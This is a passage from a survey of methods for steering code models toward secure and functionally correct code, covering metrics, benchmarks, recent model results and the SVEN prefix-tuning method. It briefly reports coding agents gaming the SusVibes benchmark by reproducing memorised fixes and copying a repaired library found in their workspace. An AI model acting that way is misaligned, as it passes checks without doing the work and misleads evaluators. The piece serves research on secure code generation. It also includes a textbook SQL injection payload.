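# Steering code models toward secure output without losing functional correctness

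## What secure and correct code means, and how each is measured

Research on secure code generation aims to make language models write code that does what the programmer asked and that an attacker cannot turn against its users. Models often write programs that run and pass their tests but contain a flaw that hostile input can exploit. Steering means any intervention intended to make a model's code more secure. Researchers have retrained models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, restricted the words a model may produce, altered its internal activations, rewarded it for code that withstands attack, and run security scanners on its drafts. They evaluate each method by comparing the steered model with the base model, which is the same model without the intervention.

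Security scores are hard to compare because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. A model can therefore score better by learning to write less code or to write nonsense. Much of the disagreement over whether steering works comes from how each study counted such programs.

### How a model comes to write a vulnerable program

A language model writes code one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Given the prompt x and the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on that it has already written, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A decoding procedure picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole program of N tokens is the product of the steps:

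P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_{N−1})

Code models usually sample their output at random, so the same prompt yields different programs on different runs, some secure and some not. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) traces the vulnerable programs to the models' training on code written by people, which contains bad coding habits.

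One of the tasks in that paper is a web function that unsubscribes a visitor by deleting an email address from a database. Reduced to its core, it has a vulnerable and a secure solution:

```python
# works, but vulnerable
def unsubscribe(db, email):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# works, and secure
def unsubscribe(db, email):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
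```

Both versions delete the right row when given an ordinary address, so both pass an ordinary functional test. In the first version, though, the address becomes part of the database command. If a visitor submits `x' OR '1'='1`, the command's condition is true of every row, and the database empties the table. In the second version, the question mark is a placeholder, and the database receives the address separately as data. It looks for a user with that literal address and finds none.

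The bodies of the two functions are identical up to `email = `. The next token, a quotation mark or a question mark, determines whether the program is safe. Tokens that differ between a secure program and its vulnerable version are called security-critical tokens, and they make up a small part of most programs.

### Classes of weakness

The flaw in the first version is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. Each CWE number identifies a type of mistake, not a specific bug in a particular product. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) describes several others that recur in research on generated code. In path traversal (CWE-22), input selects a file the user should not reach. In cross-site scripting (CWE-79), unescaped input ends up in a web page. Deserialization of untrusted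 data (CWE-502) means rebuilding objects from bytes that an attacker may have supplied. Out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125) and integer overflows (CWE-190) are memory and arithmetic errors typical of C. Command injection (CWE-78) resembles SQL injection, except that the input reaches the operating system's command line.

Researchers label training examples and test tasks by CWE, which lets them test whether a method helps on a vulnerability class left out of its training data. These labels also narrow what "secure" means, since many studies check a program only for the weakness its task targets. Santos de Moura and colleagues, for instance, count code as secure when it passes a set of targeted security tests, though it could still have an unrelated flaw.

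### Deciding that a program is secure

A study's security oracle is whatever it uses to decide whether code is secure. Most studies use a static analyzer, security tests, a working exploit, or a human or model judge, and the choice greatly affects the result.

A static analyzer, such as CodeQL, Bandit or Semgrep, searches code for patterns known to be dangerous without running it. Analyzers take little effort to run and need no test written for the task, which helps explain why early studies relied on them. But their rules describe how code is written and only indirectly what it does. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a CodeQL rule for careless checks on web addresses (CWE-20). The rule looks for a few known mistakes, such as using Python's `startswith` or `endswith` for the check. It catches two vulnerable programs, misses two others that differ only slightly, and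 flags one secure program.

CodeQL can miss more weaknesses than it finds. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of GitHub Copilot's code by the SecurityEval team, which created an early set of security tasks. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

Security tests run the program on hostile input and check how it behaves. Peng and colleagues set a time limit to catch programs that an attacker can stall, compile C code with a tool that reports illegal memory access, and check whether stored data is still intact. The results of such tests don't depend on how the programmer phrased the code. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, and they can also be too strict. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, took security tests from commits that fixed real vulnerabilities. They warn that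 such a test may fit one repair so closely that an equally secure alternative fails it, so they reviewed every test by hand and rewrote the ones with this fault.

The tests in *Toward Secure Code Generation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) have a related problem. They require a program to respond to hostile input by raising an exception of an accepted type. One task is to list the files in a directory. A program that returned an empty list instead of raising an exception would fail, even if it never ran the injected command.

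Exploits are attacks on a running application. *BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) uses them on web backends, the server side of web applications. One task is to build an online calculator. The functional test sends it 3 + 4 − 2 and checks that the result is 5. One exploit sends program code instead of a sum to see whether the server executes it (CWE-94, code injection), and another sends a tower of powers large enough to exhaust the server's resources (CWE-400). A successful attack shows that the program is insecure, but a program that survives every attack may still be vulnerable to others, so the share of survivors is an upper bound on the share of secure programs. The share of programs that pass a set of security tests is also an upper bound, for the same reason.

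Human reviewers can notice flaws that no rule or test anticipated, but they are slow, and studies tend to use them on small samples. Some researchers use another language model as the reviewer instead. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) compared two model judges with a manual review of roughly 40 programs. Llama3.3-70B labeled every program vulnerable, but half of them were not. Qwen2.5-72B did little better, and in one case it reported sensitive data leaking through a log when the program did no logging. Analyzers made the opposite error. CodeQL passed 19 of the 21 programs that the reviewers found vulnerable.

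Even an accurate security check doesn't show that a program does its job. Steered models have written code that has no vulnerabilities but doesn't work. Fu and colleagues tested SVEN, a steering method from 2023 that adds a short trained prefix to the model's input. When asked for a function that pings a web address, the steered model wrote only comments, and when asked to unsubscribe a user, it wrote the meaningless query `SELECT ?`. Dai and colleagues found a program that steering had reduced to its import lines and a function header.

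Functional correctness therefore needs its own check, usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Unit tests can also miss errors, so Santos de Moura and colleagues prefer to call a program that passes them "functionally plausible" rather than correct.

### The rates, and an invented example

The standard measure of functional correctness is pass@k. Researchers draw n programs for a task, count the c programs that pass all the unit tests, and estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts passes:

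pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n all fail. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the share of programs that pass. Researchers average the result over all tasks. Most comparisons of steering methods use k = 1, which corresponds to a developer accepting the first answer.

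Three further rates take security into account. The secure rate is the share of generated programs in which the oracle finds no vulnerability, whether or not they work. The joint rate is the share of all attempts that are both correct and secure. The secure share of working programs is the share of programs passing the functional tests that are also secure.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for one task before steering and 100 after it.

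| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 80 | 50 |
| Working programs that are secure | 45 | 42 |
| Broken programs that look clean | 15 of 20 | 48 of 50 |
| Secure rate | 60% | 90% |
| pass@1 | 80% | 50% |
| Joint rate | 45% | 42% |
| Secure share of working programs | 56% | 84% |

The secure rate rises by 30 points, even though the number of programs that are both secure and working falls from 45 to 42. The increase comes from broken programs that look secure, which go from 15 to 48. A paper that reported only the secure rate would make this look like a large success.

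The secure share of working programs also rises, from 56% to 84%, and this figure is harder to dismiss. Working but vulnerable programs, which a developer is likely to adopt without noticing the flaw, fall from 35 to 8. A developer who keeps asking until the tests pass would get a secure program far more often after steering, but would need two attempts on average instead of 1.25. A developer who takes the first answer is slightly less likely to get a program that is both secure and working. The joint rate is therefore the better single number for one attempt, but it doesn't show the drop in working but vulnerable programs, and pass@1 has to be reported with it to show how much functional correctness was lost.

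Fu and colleagues measured such a reversal on a prompt about cross-site scripting. Steering the base model with SVEN raised its secure rate from 22.8% to 100% but lowered its joint rate from 18% to 4%.

### The same rates under other names

Papers use a confusing variety of names for these quantities.

| Term | What it counts | Names in papers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure rate | secure, working or not | SVEN-SR, Security Rate, SR, Secure@1, S@1, S-Pass@1 |
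| pass@1 | working, secure or not | func@1, F@1, FuncPass, F-Pass@1 |
| Joint rate | working and secure, among all attempts | secure-pass@1, sec-pass@1, func-sec@1, FS@1, FuncSec, SecPass, combined rate |
| Secure share of working programs | secure, among those that work | secure@1pass, sec@1pass, Secure@Pass1, SecRatio |

Some metric names are misleading. Wang, Cao and colleagues use "Secure-Pass@1" for a secure rate, which counts programs that pass the security tests whether or not they function correctly. Their "Pass@1" is a joint rate, because it covers both functional and security tests. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls the joint rate SecPass, although the name suggests a measure of security alone. In *SALLM* (2023), "secure@k" is the share of prompts for which all k samples are free of vulnerabilities, so a high score is harder to reach as k grows, unlike with pass@k,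 where it gets easier.

SVEN-SR, the oldest form of the secure rate covered here, is the percentage of distinct programs that compile and are secure, out of all distinct programs that compile. Fu and colleagues give the example of a model that writes nine copies of one vulnerable program and a single secure one. Its SVEN-SR is 50%, though a developer would get a secure program one time in ten. Newer work mostly uses SVEN-SR as a secondary measure. *DeepGuard* (2026) and *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) both use the joint rate as their main measure and report SVEN-SR next to it. *CAT-RAG* (2026) still uses a secure rate as its primary metric, and computes it with different analyzers on different benchmarks.

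For a single task, the joint rate equals pass@1 times the secure share of working programs; in the example, 0.80 × 0.5625 = 0.45. This usually does not hold for the averages in published tables. For the base model CodeGen-2.7B under ordinary sampling, Fu and colleagues report 49.89% pass@1 and a secure share of 40.86%, which multiply to about 20%, but the joint rate they report is 26.07%. The gap arises because they compute each figure task by task before averaging, and count the secure share as zero for any task on which no program works. *SEEK* (2026) follows the same convention.

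Santos de Moura and colleagues instead pool all the working programs in a group of tasks and report the percentage that are insecure, which they call the conditional vulnerability rate. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the percentage that are secure, but that differs from the figure calculated task by task.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports improvements relative to the baseline score, so a rise from 40% to 50% counts as a 25% improvement. Most of the other papers would report the same rise as ten percentage points.

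### Partial credit

The joint rate gives nothing to a secure program that fails a single unit test. Dai and colleagues consider this too harsh, since a developer may need to add only a line or two. Their alternative, SAFE@k, scores each of k programs and takes the mean:

SAFE@k = (1/k) · Σ sᵢ · (e^{pᵢ} − 1) / (e − 1)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the oracle finds no vulnerability in program i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the share of unit tests that the program passes. A secure program that passes every test scores 1, and an insecure program scores 0 regardless of how many tests it passes. For a secure program with p = 0.8, the score is (e^0.8 − 1)/(e − 1) = 1.2255/1.7183, or about 0.71. With p = 0.5 it is about 0.38. Because of the exponential, a secure program that passes only some of its tests scores below its pass share, and the last few tests add more to the score than the first few.

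The value of the partial credit depends on the tests. A program that refuses every input will pass any test that expects a refusal, and SAFE@k gives it credit for doing so. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) keeps the strict joint rate as its main outcome and adds SAFE@1 as a secondary check. Its version of SAFE@1 defines "secure" as passing security tests, while Dai and colleagues relied on static analyzers, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

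### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* that methods tested on different datasets with different analyzers cannot be ranked by their reported gains. The benchmarks below differ enough to support this argument.

HumanEval consists of 164 Python tasks, with about seven functional tests each and no tests for security. Many steering studies have used it, or similar benchmarks, to show that a steered model can still program. Peng and colleagues object that such functional benchmarks lean towards algorithmic puzzles and rarely involve files, processes or sensitive data. A model could score well on both a functional benchmark and a separate security benchmark without ever writing a program that is both correct and secure.

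The CodeGuard+ set, which Fu and colleagues assembled from two older collections, has 91 prompts in C/C++ and Python covering 34 CWEs. Unit tests check functional correctness, and a program counts as secure only if neither CodeQL nor a second analyzer, Sonar, flags it. Some prompts reveal part of the secure solution. The tasks on out-of-bounds reads specify a result of −1 when the index is out of range, which makes the need for a bounds check almost explicit. Wang, Cao and colleagues criticise the same instruction in another benchmark.

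CWEval, by Peng and colleagues, has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 CWEs. Its functional and security tests both run the program, and its task descriptions contain no hints about security. Santos de Moura and colleagues still used the same 119 tasks in October 2026, with three minor repairs to the tests.

CodeSecEval, a benchmark by Wang, Cao and colleagues, has 255 Python tasks across 77 CWEs in its current version, from October 2026, with an average of 3.6 functional and 4.7 security tests per task. Its SecEvalPlus subset contains 140 of these tasks, ten for each of 14 common weakness types. The benchmark does not always separate function from security clearly. One task outside that subset asks for a function called `getPickleData`, after Python's pickle format for stored objects, but its tests require the function to read a different format and reject pickles.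 A program that reads pickles, as the name suggests, therefore fails both the functional and the security tests.

BaxBench tests whether models can write complete web backends. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks in six languages, and it covers 13 CWEs. It measures correctness with functional tests and security with expert-written exploits. Wang, Peng and colleagues still used the 392-task version in 2026.

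Zhao and colleagues' SusVibes benchmark tests agents, meaning models that can browse a code repository, edit files and run commands. Each task asks for a feature that a human developer once implemented with a vulnerability, and the reference solution averages 175 lines. The benchmark checks solutions with functional and security tests that people wrote for the original projects, though some of the tests have since been revised. The current version has 186 Python tasks covering 79 CWEs, drawn from 100 repositories according to the team's ICML 2026 presentation. LeiLiLab's *SusVibes* code release describes an earlier set of 200 tasks from 108 projects, so scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

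## How often current models write insecure code without steering

A steering method has to improve on what a model does with an ordinary programming request. In tests from the second half of 2026, leading models solved most of the tasks, but well under half of their attempts were both correct and secure. That share has risen considerably within a year, so a method that helped 2025 models may help newer ones much less.

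### Adding features to real projects

In SusVibes, an agent adds a feature to an existing code repository. At ICML 2026, Zhao reported that the agent with the best functional score solved 57% of the tasks correctly but only 11.8% both correctly and securely. Nearly four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. Across all 12 combinations of agent and model, an average of less than 10% of tasks were solved both correctly and securely.

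Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, has since run newer models on SusVibes tasks, testing each one inside agent software such as Cursor, Codex or Claude Code. The June figures below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) and, for Claude Fable 5, from Compagna (2026). The September figures come from a later post by Compagna (2026). The last column is the joint rate divided by pass@1.

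| Agent software and model | Published | pass@1 | Joint rate | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | June | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | June | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.5 Flash | June | 79.3% | 17.9% | 23% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | June | 59.8% | 19.0% | 32% |
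| Codex, GPT-5.5 | June | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | June | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

Correctness alone can't explain the rise in the joint rate. Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code solved about the same share of tasks, but the joint rate of the newer model was more than three times as high. Even so, more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions failed the security tests. (Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, puts its joint rate at 37.4%, a difference of about one task.)

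The joint rate also depends on the agent software. Fable 5 had a joint rate of 19.0% in Claude Code, but Endor Labs measured 29% for the same model in Cursor. Researchers who changed the agent software along with the steering method could mistake a ten-point difference like this for a security gain from steering.

Models can also solve SusVibes tasks from memory, because the projects and their fixes are public. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit that confirmed 182 cases of cheating, including 137 in which a model reproduced a published fix from its training data. In one of these, the model reproduced the original developers' comments on which file types a website may display, although the task did not contain them. In another case, an agent found an installed copy of the repaired library in its workspace and copied the function character for character. Endor Labs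 also corrected its scoring, which had passed some programs that failed the relevant security test. Together, the audit and the corrected scoring cut the joint rate of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from 23.5% to 14.5%.

The audit relied on obvious evidence such as long copied comments, typos and vulnerability identifiers. It would probably miss a memorized fix that had been reworded, so the corrected rates may still be too high. Compagna wrote in June that future runs would use a strengthened set of tasks, so the June and September results in the table are less comparable than they appear.

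Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report found a similar gap in a second test of recent models. Checkmarx, which also sells code security, paid for the test but said it did not design it or influence the conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Kabanov gave 200 coding tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but their code was both correct and secure on only 24% to 36%. In one test, the model that wrote the most correct code ranked last for security.

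Kabanov used both SusVibes and CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short code snippets. Lagonsin does not specify which produced these ranges, but CyberSecEval seems more likely, since Kabanov used its 2023 results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare model generations. On SusVibes, Endor Labs measured joint rates of 14.5% to 24.0% for the same four models.

### Short programs

Joint rates depend heavily on how much code a task requires. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ 32B, an open-weight reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers). Without any request for security, the model had a joint rate of 48.2% on CWEval's short tasks and about 18% on BaxBench's complete web backends, even after extra training on the BaxBench answer format. QwQ is much older than the models in the table, so these scores are better evidence about the two benchmarks than about current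 systems.

Veracode, which sells code scanners, has tracked more than 100 models on short coding tasks, using a method described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). Each model has to complete 80 functions, each described in a comment. The tasks cover Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, with five tasks for each pairing of a language with one of four weaknesses: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and insecure cryptographic algorithms. The prompts do not mention security, and Veracode uses its own static analyzer to check the code.

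Veracode checks whether the code is syntactically valid but does not test whether it works. Its "pass rate" therefore measures how often code is secure, not how often it is both secure and functionally correct. The 56% average in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026) is therefore not directly comparable to Kabanov's 24% to 36%.

That average had barely moved from 55% in the first report a year earlier. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of the 11 newest models scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) adds that models built for coding did no better than general ones (51% against 52%), and that size made little difference. Reasoning models averaged 56%, five points more than the others.

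In late October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62% and called it the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the lead at 73%. The results for each weakness, which Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, took from the October update, look much less like a turning point:

| Weakness | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
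|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

In log injection, an attacker's input reaches a log file unfiltered, which lets the attacker forge entries, for example. Neither log injection nor cross-site scripting comes close to the other two classes.

Vonk also noticed that the averages do not match. The 18 models' October scores do average 62%, but the scores for the four weaknesses average only 50.4%. Vonk suggests that unequal numbers of tasks could explain the gap. However, the method Veracode described in the spring has 20 tasks for each weakness, and the July figures have a similar gap, with the four weaknesses averaging 49% against a headline of 56%. Perhaps the breakdown by weakness includes older models that the headline figure leaves out.

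The headline gain is also hard to interpret because Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so the average could rise without any individual model improving. Veracode gave the previous high as 68%, but the new record of 73% is only one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) had reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. On an 80-task test, one point is less than a single task.

### What a failure rate leaves unexplained

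These surveys measure the gap between working and secure code on particular sets of tasks, so they cannot show how much of the world's AI-written code is vulnerable. SusVibes consists of features that a human programmer had already implemented insecurely, and every Veracode task has a tempting insecure solution. Plenty of everyday coding tasks, such as sorting a list of dates, have no such solution. Veracode's tests therefore do not support its conclusion that "nearly half of all AI-generated code" contains known vulnerabilities.

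The SusVibes scores do not show that agents are worse than people, because the benchmark includes only tasks that human programmers failed.

The surveys also provide little evidence about why models write insecure code. Veracode suggests that models learn from public code full of old mistakes, that developers of models reward working code over secure code, and that models cannot follow data through a large program. All three are plausible, but Veracode did not test them, for instance by comparing models trained on different data. The third does not fit Veracode's own benchmark well, because the model only has to complete a function. A model might instead leave a web page's text unescaped on the assumption that another part of the application escapes it. The analyzer might also fail to recognise some protections and flag safe code, which would lower the scores for cross-site scripting and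 log injection.

In Kabanov's audit, the models could often name the right defence when asked, and in several cases a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote vulnerable code anyway. Lack of knowledge cannot explain those cases, so there is some reason to expect that steering could work without teaching a model anything new about security. The audit does not show which steering method would succeed.

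A survey also can't be used to predict what a given steering method would change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 differ in training data, size, training procedure and much else, any of which could explain the difference in their scores. Isolating the effect of steering requires comparing the steered model with its base model on the same tasks and in the same agent software.

### Asking for secure code

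The simplest comparison is between prompts with and without a security reminder, a sentence that asks for secure code. A reminder requires no training data or access to the model's weights, but the user has to think of adding it, and the model may respond with the wrong precaution. Wang, Mündler and colleagues asked QwQ 32B for a function that greets a user by name on a web page. Without a reminder, the model inserted the name unescaped, which allows cross-site scripting. With a reminder, its reasoning addressed security, but the code only stripped spaces from the name and remained vulnerable.

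Security reminders can also make models worse at programming. Wang, Mündler and colleagues also tested them on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems that don't focus on security. The share of correct solutions fell by 4.1 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by 6.2 for o3. They sampled one solution per problem, so some of the drop may be due to chance, but both models declined. They also cite earlier work, including BaxBench and CWEval, in which security prompts lowered functional correctness. A developer who puts the reminder in a standing instruction would see this drop in correctness across all requests, including the many with no security risk.

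SusVibes tested prompts with CWE hints, which either named the weakness known to be a risk in the task or let the model choose the likely ones. According to Zhao, security improved by only about three points, while functional correctness fell by as much as seven. A general request for secure code gives the model less guidance, so it is unlikely to help much more.

Both o3 and o4-mini date from 2025, and newer models may respond differently. In Kabanov's more recent test, an instruction to follow security best practice improved results on repository tasks by 1 to 8 points, depending on the model. Lagonsin gives no figure for the instruction's effect on correctness, so it is unclear whether it still reduces correctness as much as it did on o3. A training method that raises the joint rate by five points over an unprompted model might do no better than adding this one-sentence instruction, so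 a fair test would compare the two.

Kabanov also tried more demanding instructions. Telling the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Having them first write a threat model, a list of ways someone might attack the program, raised the joint rate to 43–49%. Adding a separate security review after the code was written raised it to 47–56%. The extra steps took four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

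## Prefix tuning, tested with security and correctness measured on different tasks

A learned signal can replace a written reminder. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, introduced SVEN, which puts a few trained vectors before the prompt without changing the model's weights. Later studies often borrow from SVEN or use it as a baseline. Several also share a weakness of its evaluation, which measured security and functional correctness on different tasks.

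### The learned prefix

When a language model predicts a token, it uses internal states stored for all the earlier tokens. SVEN inserts a prefix of artificial states before the first real token, as if the prompt had begun a few words earlier. For CodeGen-2.7B, an open code model with 2.7 billion parameters, the prefix is eight positions long and adds 0.094% to the parameter count. Training the prefix takes about an hour but requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as a service rarely give.

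Each word in a written prompt corresponds to a fixed vector, but training can give a prefix any values, so a prefix can influence a model in ways that no text can. He and Vechev also tried prompting CodeGen-2.7B with a comment stating that the following code is secure, and it had no effect on security. Newer models do respond to such requests. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that an instruction to write secure code substantially improved all six commercial models tested.

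The same procedure can train a prefix toward insecure code, and SVEN trains the secure and insecure prefixes together so that each serves as a contrast for the other.

### Training data

The dataset contains 803 pairs of Python or C/C++ functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. It covers nine CWEs unevenly. Of the 1,606 functions, 408 concern SQL injection and only 86 concern integer overflow.

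He and Vechev drew the pairs from three existing collections of GitHub commits labeled as security fixes, and inspected them by hand. Many labels were wrong. One collection listed a commit as a path traversal fix because its message contained words such as "path" and "fix", though the commit only changed a directory name. Other commits mixed a real fix with unrelated rewriting, or used functions that exist in only one project. When He and Vechev trained on the uncurated commits, they had about 19 times as many pairs but got worse results for both security and correctness.

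### The three loss terms

Training adjusts the prefix to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired ones. SVEN's loss treats security-critical tokens differently from the rest of the program, using a mask mₜ that is 1 if the repair changed token xₜ and 0 otherwise.

He and Vechev set the mask for repaired programs by comparing them with the vulnerable versions character by character. In vulnerable programs they mark whole changed lines instead, because many repairs only add something, such as a call that escapes text before it enters a web page, and a character comparison would then mark nothing.

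In the formulas below, c is the program's label, secure or vulnerable. P_c is the model's probability with the matching prefix attached, P_¬c is its probability with the opposite prefix, and P is the base model's probability. The tokens before xₜ are written x_<t.

The first term is the ordinary language modeling loss, restricted to the marked tokens:

L_LM = − Σₜ mₜ · log P_c(xₜ | x_<t)

It falls as the secure prefix makes the repaired tokens more likely. The second term is contrastive and compares the two prefixes on the same tokens:

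L_CT = − Σₜ mₜ · log [ P_c(xₜ | x_<t) / (P_c(xₜ | x_<t) + P_¬c(xₜ | x_<t)) ]

Suppose the secure prefix gives the placeholder in a database query a probability of 0.6, and the insecure prefix gives it 0.2. The fraction is then 0.75. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same fraction, even though the model would rarely write the placeholder. The contrastive term only raises the secure token's probability under the secure prefix relative to the insecure one, so SVEN still needs the first term to make that token likely.

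The third term applies to the unmarked tokens:

L_KL = Σₜ (1 − mₜ) · KL( P_c(· | x_<t) ‖ P(· | x_<t) )

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. For each unmarked position, it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens with and without the prefix:

KL(P_c ‖ P) = Σᵥ P_c(v) · log [ P_c(v) / P(v) ]

This term is meant to protect correctness. Most of a program's tokens have nothing to do with its vulnerability, and the base model already predicts them well. If the prefix doesn't change those predictions, the steered model should produce the same loops, variable names and return values as the base model.

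The full loss is a weighted sum:

L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL

For CodeGen-2.7B, w_CT is 4 and w_KL is 1.6.

He and Vechev acknowledge that the KL term is "only an indirect proxy" for functional correctness. It rewards similar token probabilities, but a program can fail because of a single token. If a prefix caused a harmful change at just 0.2% of positions, independently of one another, about 18% of 100-token programs would contain at least one. The term also compares predictions on existing GitHub code, while during generation the model continues its own output, which may already contain an unfamiliar function that the prefix made more likely.

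The terms act on different tokens but adjust the same small prefix, so they can still conflict. He and Vechev found that raising w_CT above 4 damaged correctness considerably, while raising w_KL above 1.6 weakened the security gain. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) adapted SVEN to two instruction-tuned models and varied w_KL from 0.2 to 25.6. Settings that produced more secure code tended to score lower on HumanEval. He and Vechev also co-wrote this paper, so although it promotes a successor to SVEN, they had little reason to make their earlier method look bad.

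### The trial

To measure security, He and Vechev used 18 short programming scenarios covering the nine CWEs in the training data. They drew 25 completions per scenario, removed duplicates and programs that did not compile or parse, and checked the rest with a CodeQL query for the targeted weakness. They repeated this ten times. For CodeGen-2.7B, the average secure rate rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. The rates for the 350-million- and 6.1-billion-parameter versions rose from near 60% to above 85%.

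The effect of steering varied widely between scenarios. In one command injection scenario, about 2 of the base model's 22 programs were secure, compared with 19 of 20 after steering. In a C scenario that requires a check for failed memory allocation, none of the base model's 23 programs was secure, compared with 11 of 23 after steering. The secure rate fell in one scenario, by 11.3 points. That scenario tested for use-after-free, a weakness in which a program uses memory it has already released.

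Removing duplicates also left some of these rates based on very few programs. In one out-of-bounds read scenario, about 20 of the steered model's 25 completions were duplicates, so its perfect score came from four or five distinct programs.

He and Vechev measured correctness on HumanEval. They also applied SVEN to two other code models, InCoder and SantaCoder.

| Model | pass@1, base | pass@1, secure prefix | pass@100, base | pass@100, secure prefix |
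|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 6.7 | 6.0 | 18.6 | 19.3 |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 14.0 | 11.7 | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 18.6 | 16.9 | 52.2 | 50.9 |
| InCoder-6.7B | 15.7 | 16.8 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| SantaCoder-1.3B | 13.8 | 13.2 | 38.5 | 37.3 |

The paper's abstract says that SVEN "closely matches the original LMs in functional correctness". That is fair for the pass@100 scores, which show that the steered models can still solve nearly as many problems when given 100 attempts, but too generous for the 2.7B model's pass@1. That score fell by 2.3 percentage points, from 14.0 to 11.7, a loss of about one in six correct first answers. The relative losses for the other two CodeGen models were about 10% and 9%. HumanEval is small and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores, so the exact size of each loss is uncertain. However, pass@1 fell for four of the five models, including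 the one with the headline security result, and rose slightly for InCoder.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports the same HumanEval scores for the three CodeGen models, to the last digit, so these should not count as an independent reproduction. The paper's own tests scored security and correctness on the same programs, and few of SVEN's programs passed both. Rewording the prompts also lowered SVEN's secure rate.

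### What the separate tests leave open

He and Vechev measured security and correctness on separate sets of programs, with no unit tests for the security scenarios and no security check of the HumanEval solutions. The two models differed only in the prefix, so the trial is good evidence that SVEN reduces the weaknesses CodeQL checks for. It does not show whether the steered model writes more programs that are both secure and correct.

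HumanEval could also understate how much the prefix harms correctness, because its algorithmic puzzles involve little code that the prefix would change. The prefix changes much more on database or file-handling tasks, for which the trial has no correctness scores. A HumanEval score would never reflect a failure like the meaningless database query that Fu and colleagues later got from SVEN.

The security results provide only a weak check on correctness. Of the 450 completions in each run, an average of 20 from the base model and about 17 from the steered model failed to compile or parse, so an increase in syntax errors can't explain the higher secure rate. But parsing doesn't show that the code works, since a Python file containing only comments also parses, and CodeQL will find nothing wrong with it.

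Unit tests for the 18 security scenarios would have largely shown whether the secure programs were also correct. If 92.3% of a model's programs are secure, the share that is both secure and correct can be at most 7.7 points below its pass@1 on the same programs. Without that pass@1, the share could be anywhere from zero to 92.3%. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) still cites the rise in the security rate from 59% to 92%, though it adds Fu and colleagues' warning about lost correctness.

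### Later prefix and prompt tuning

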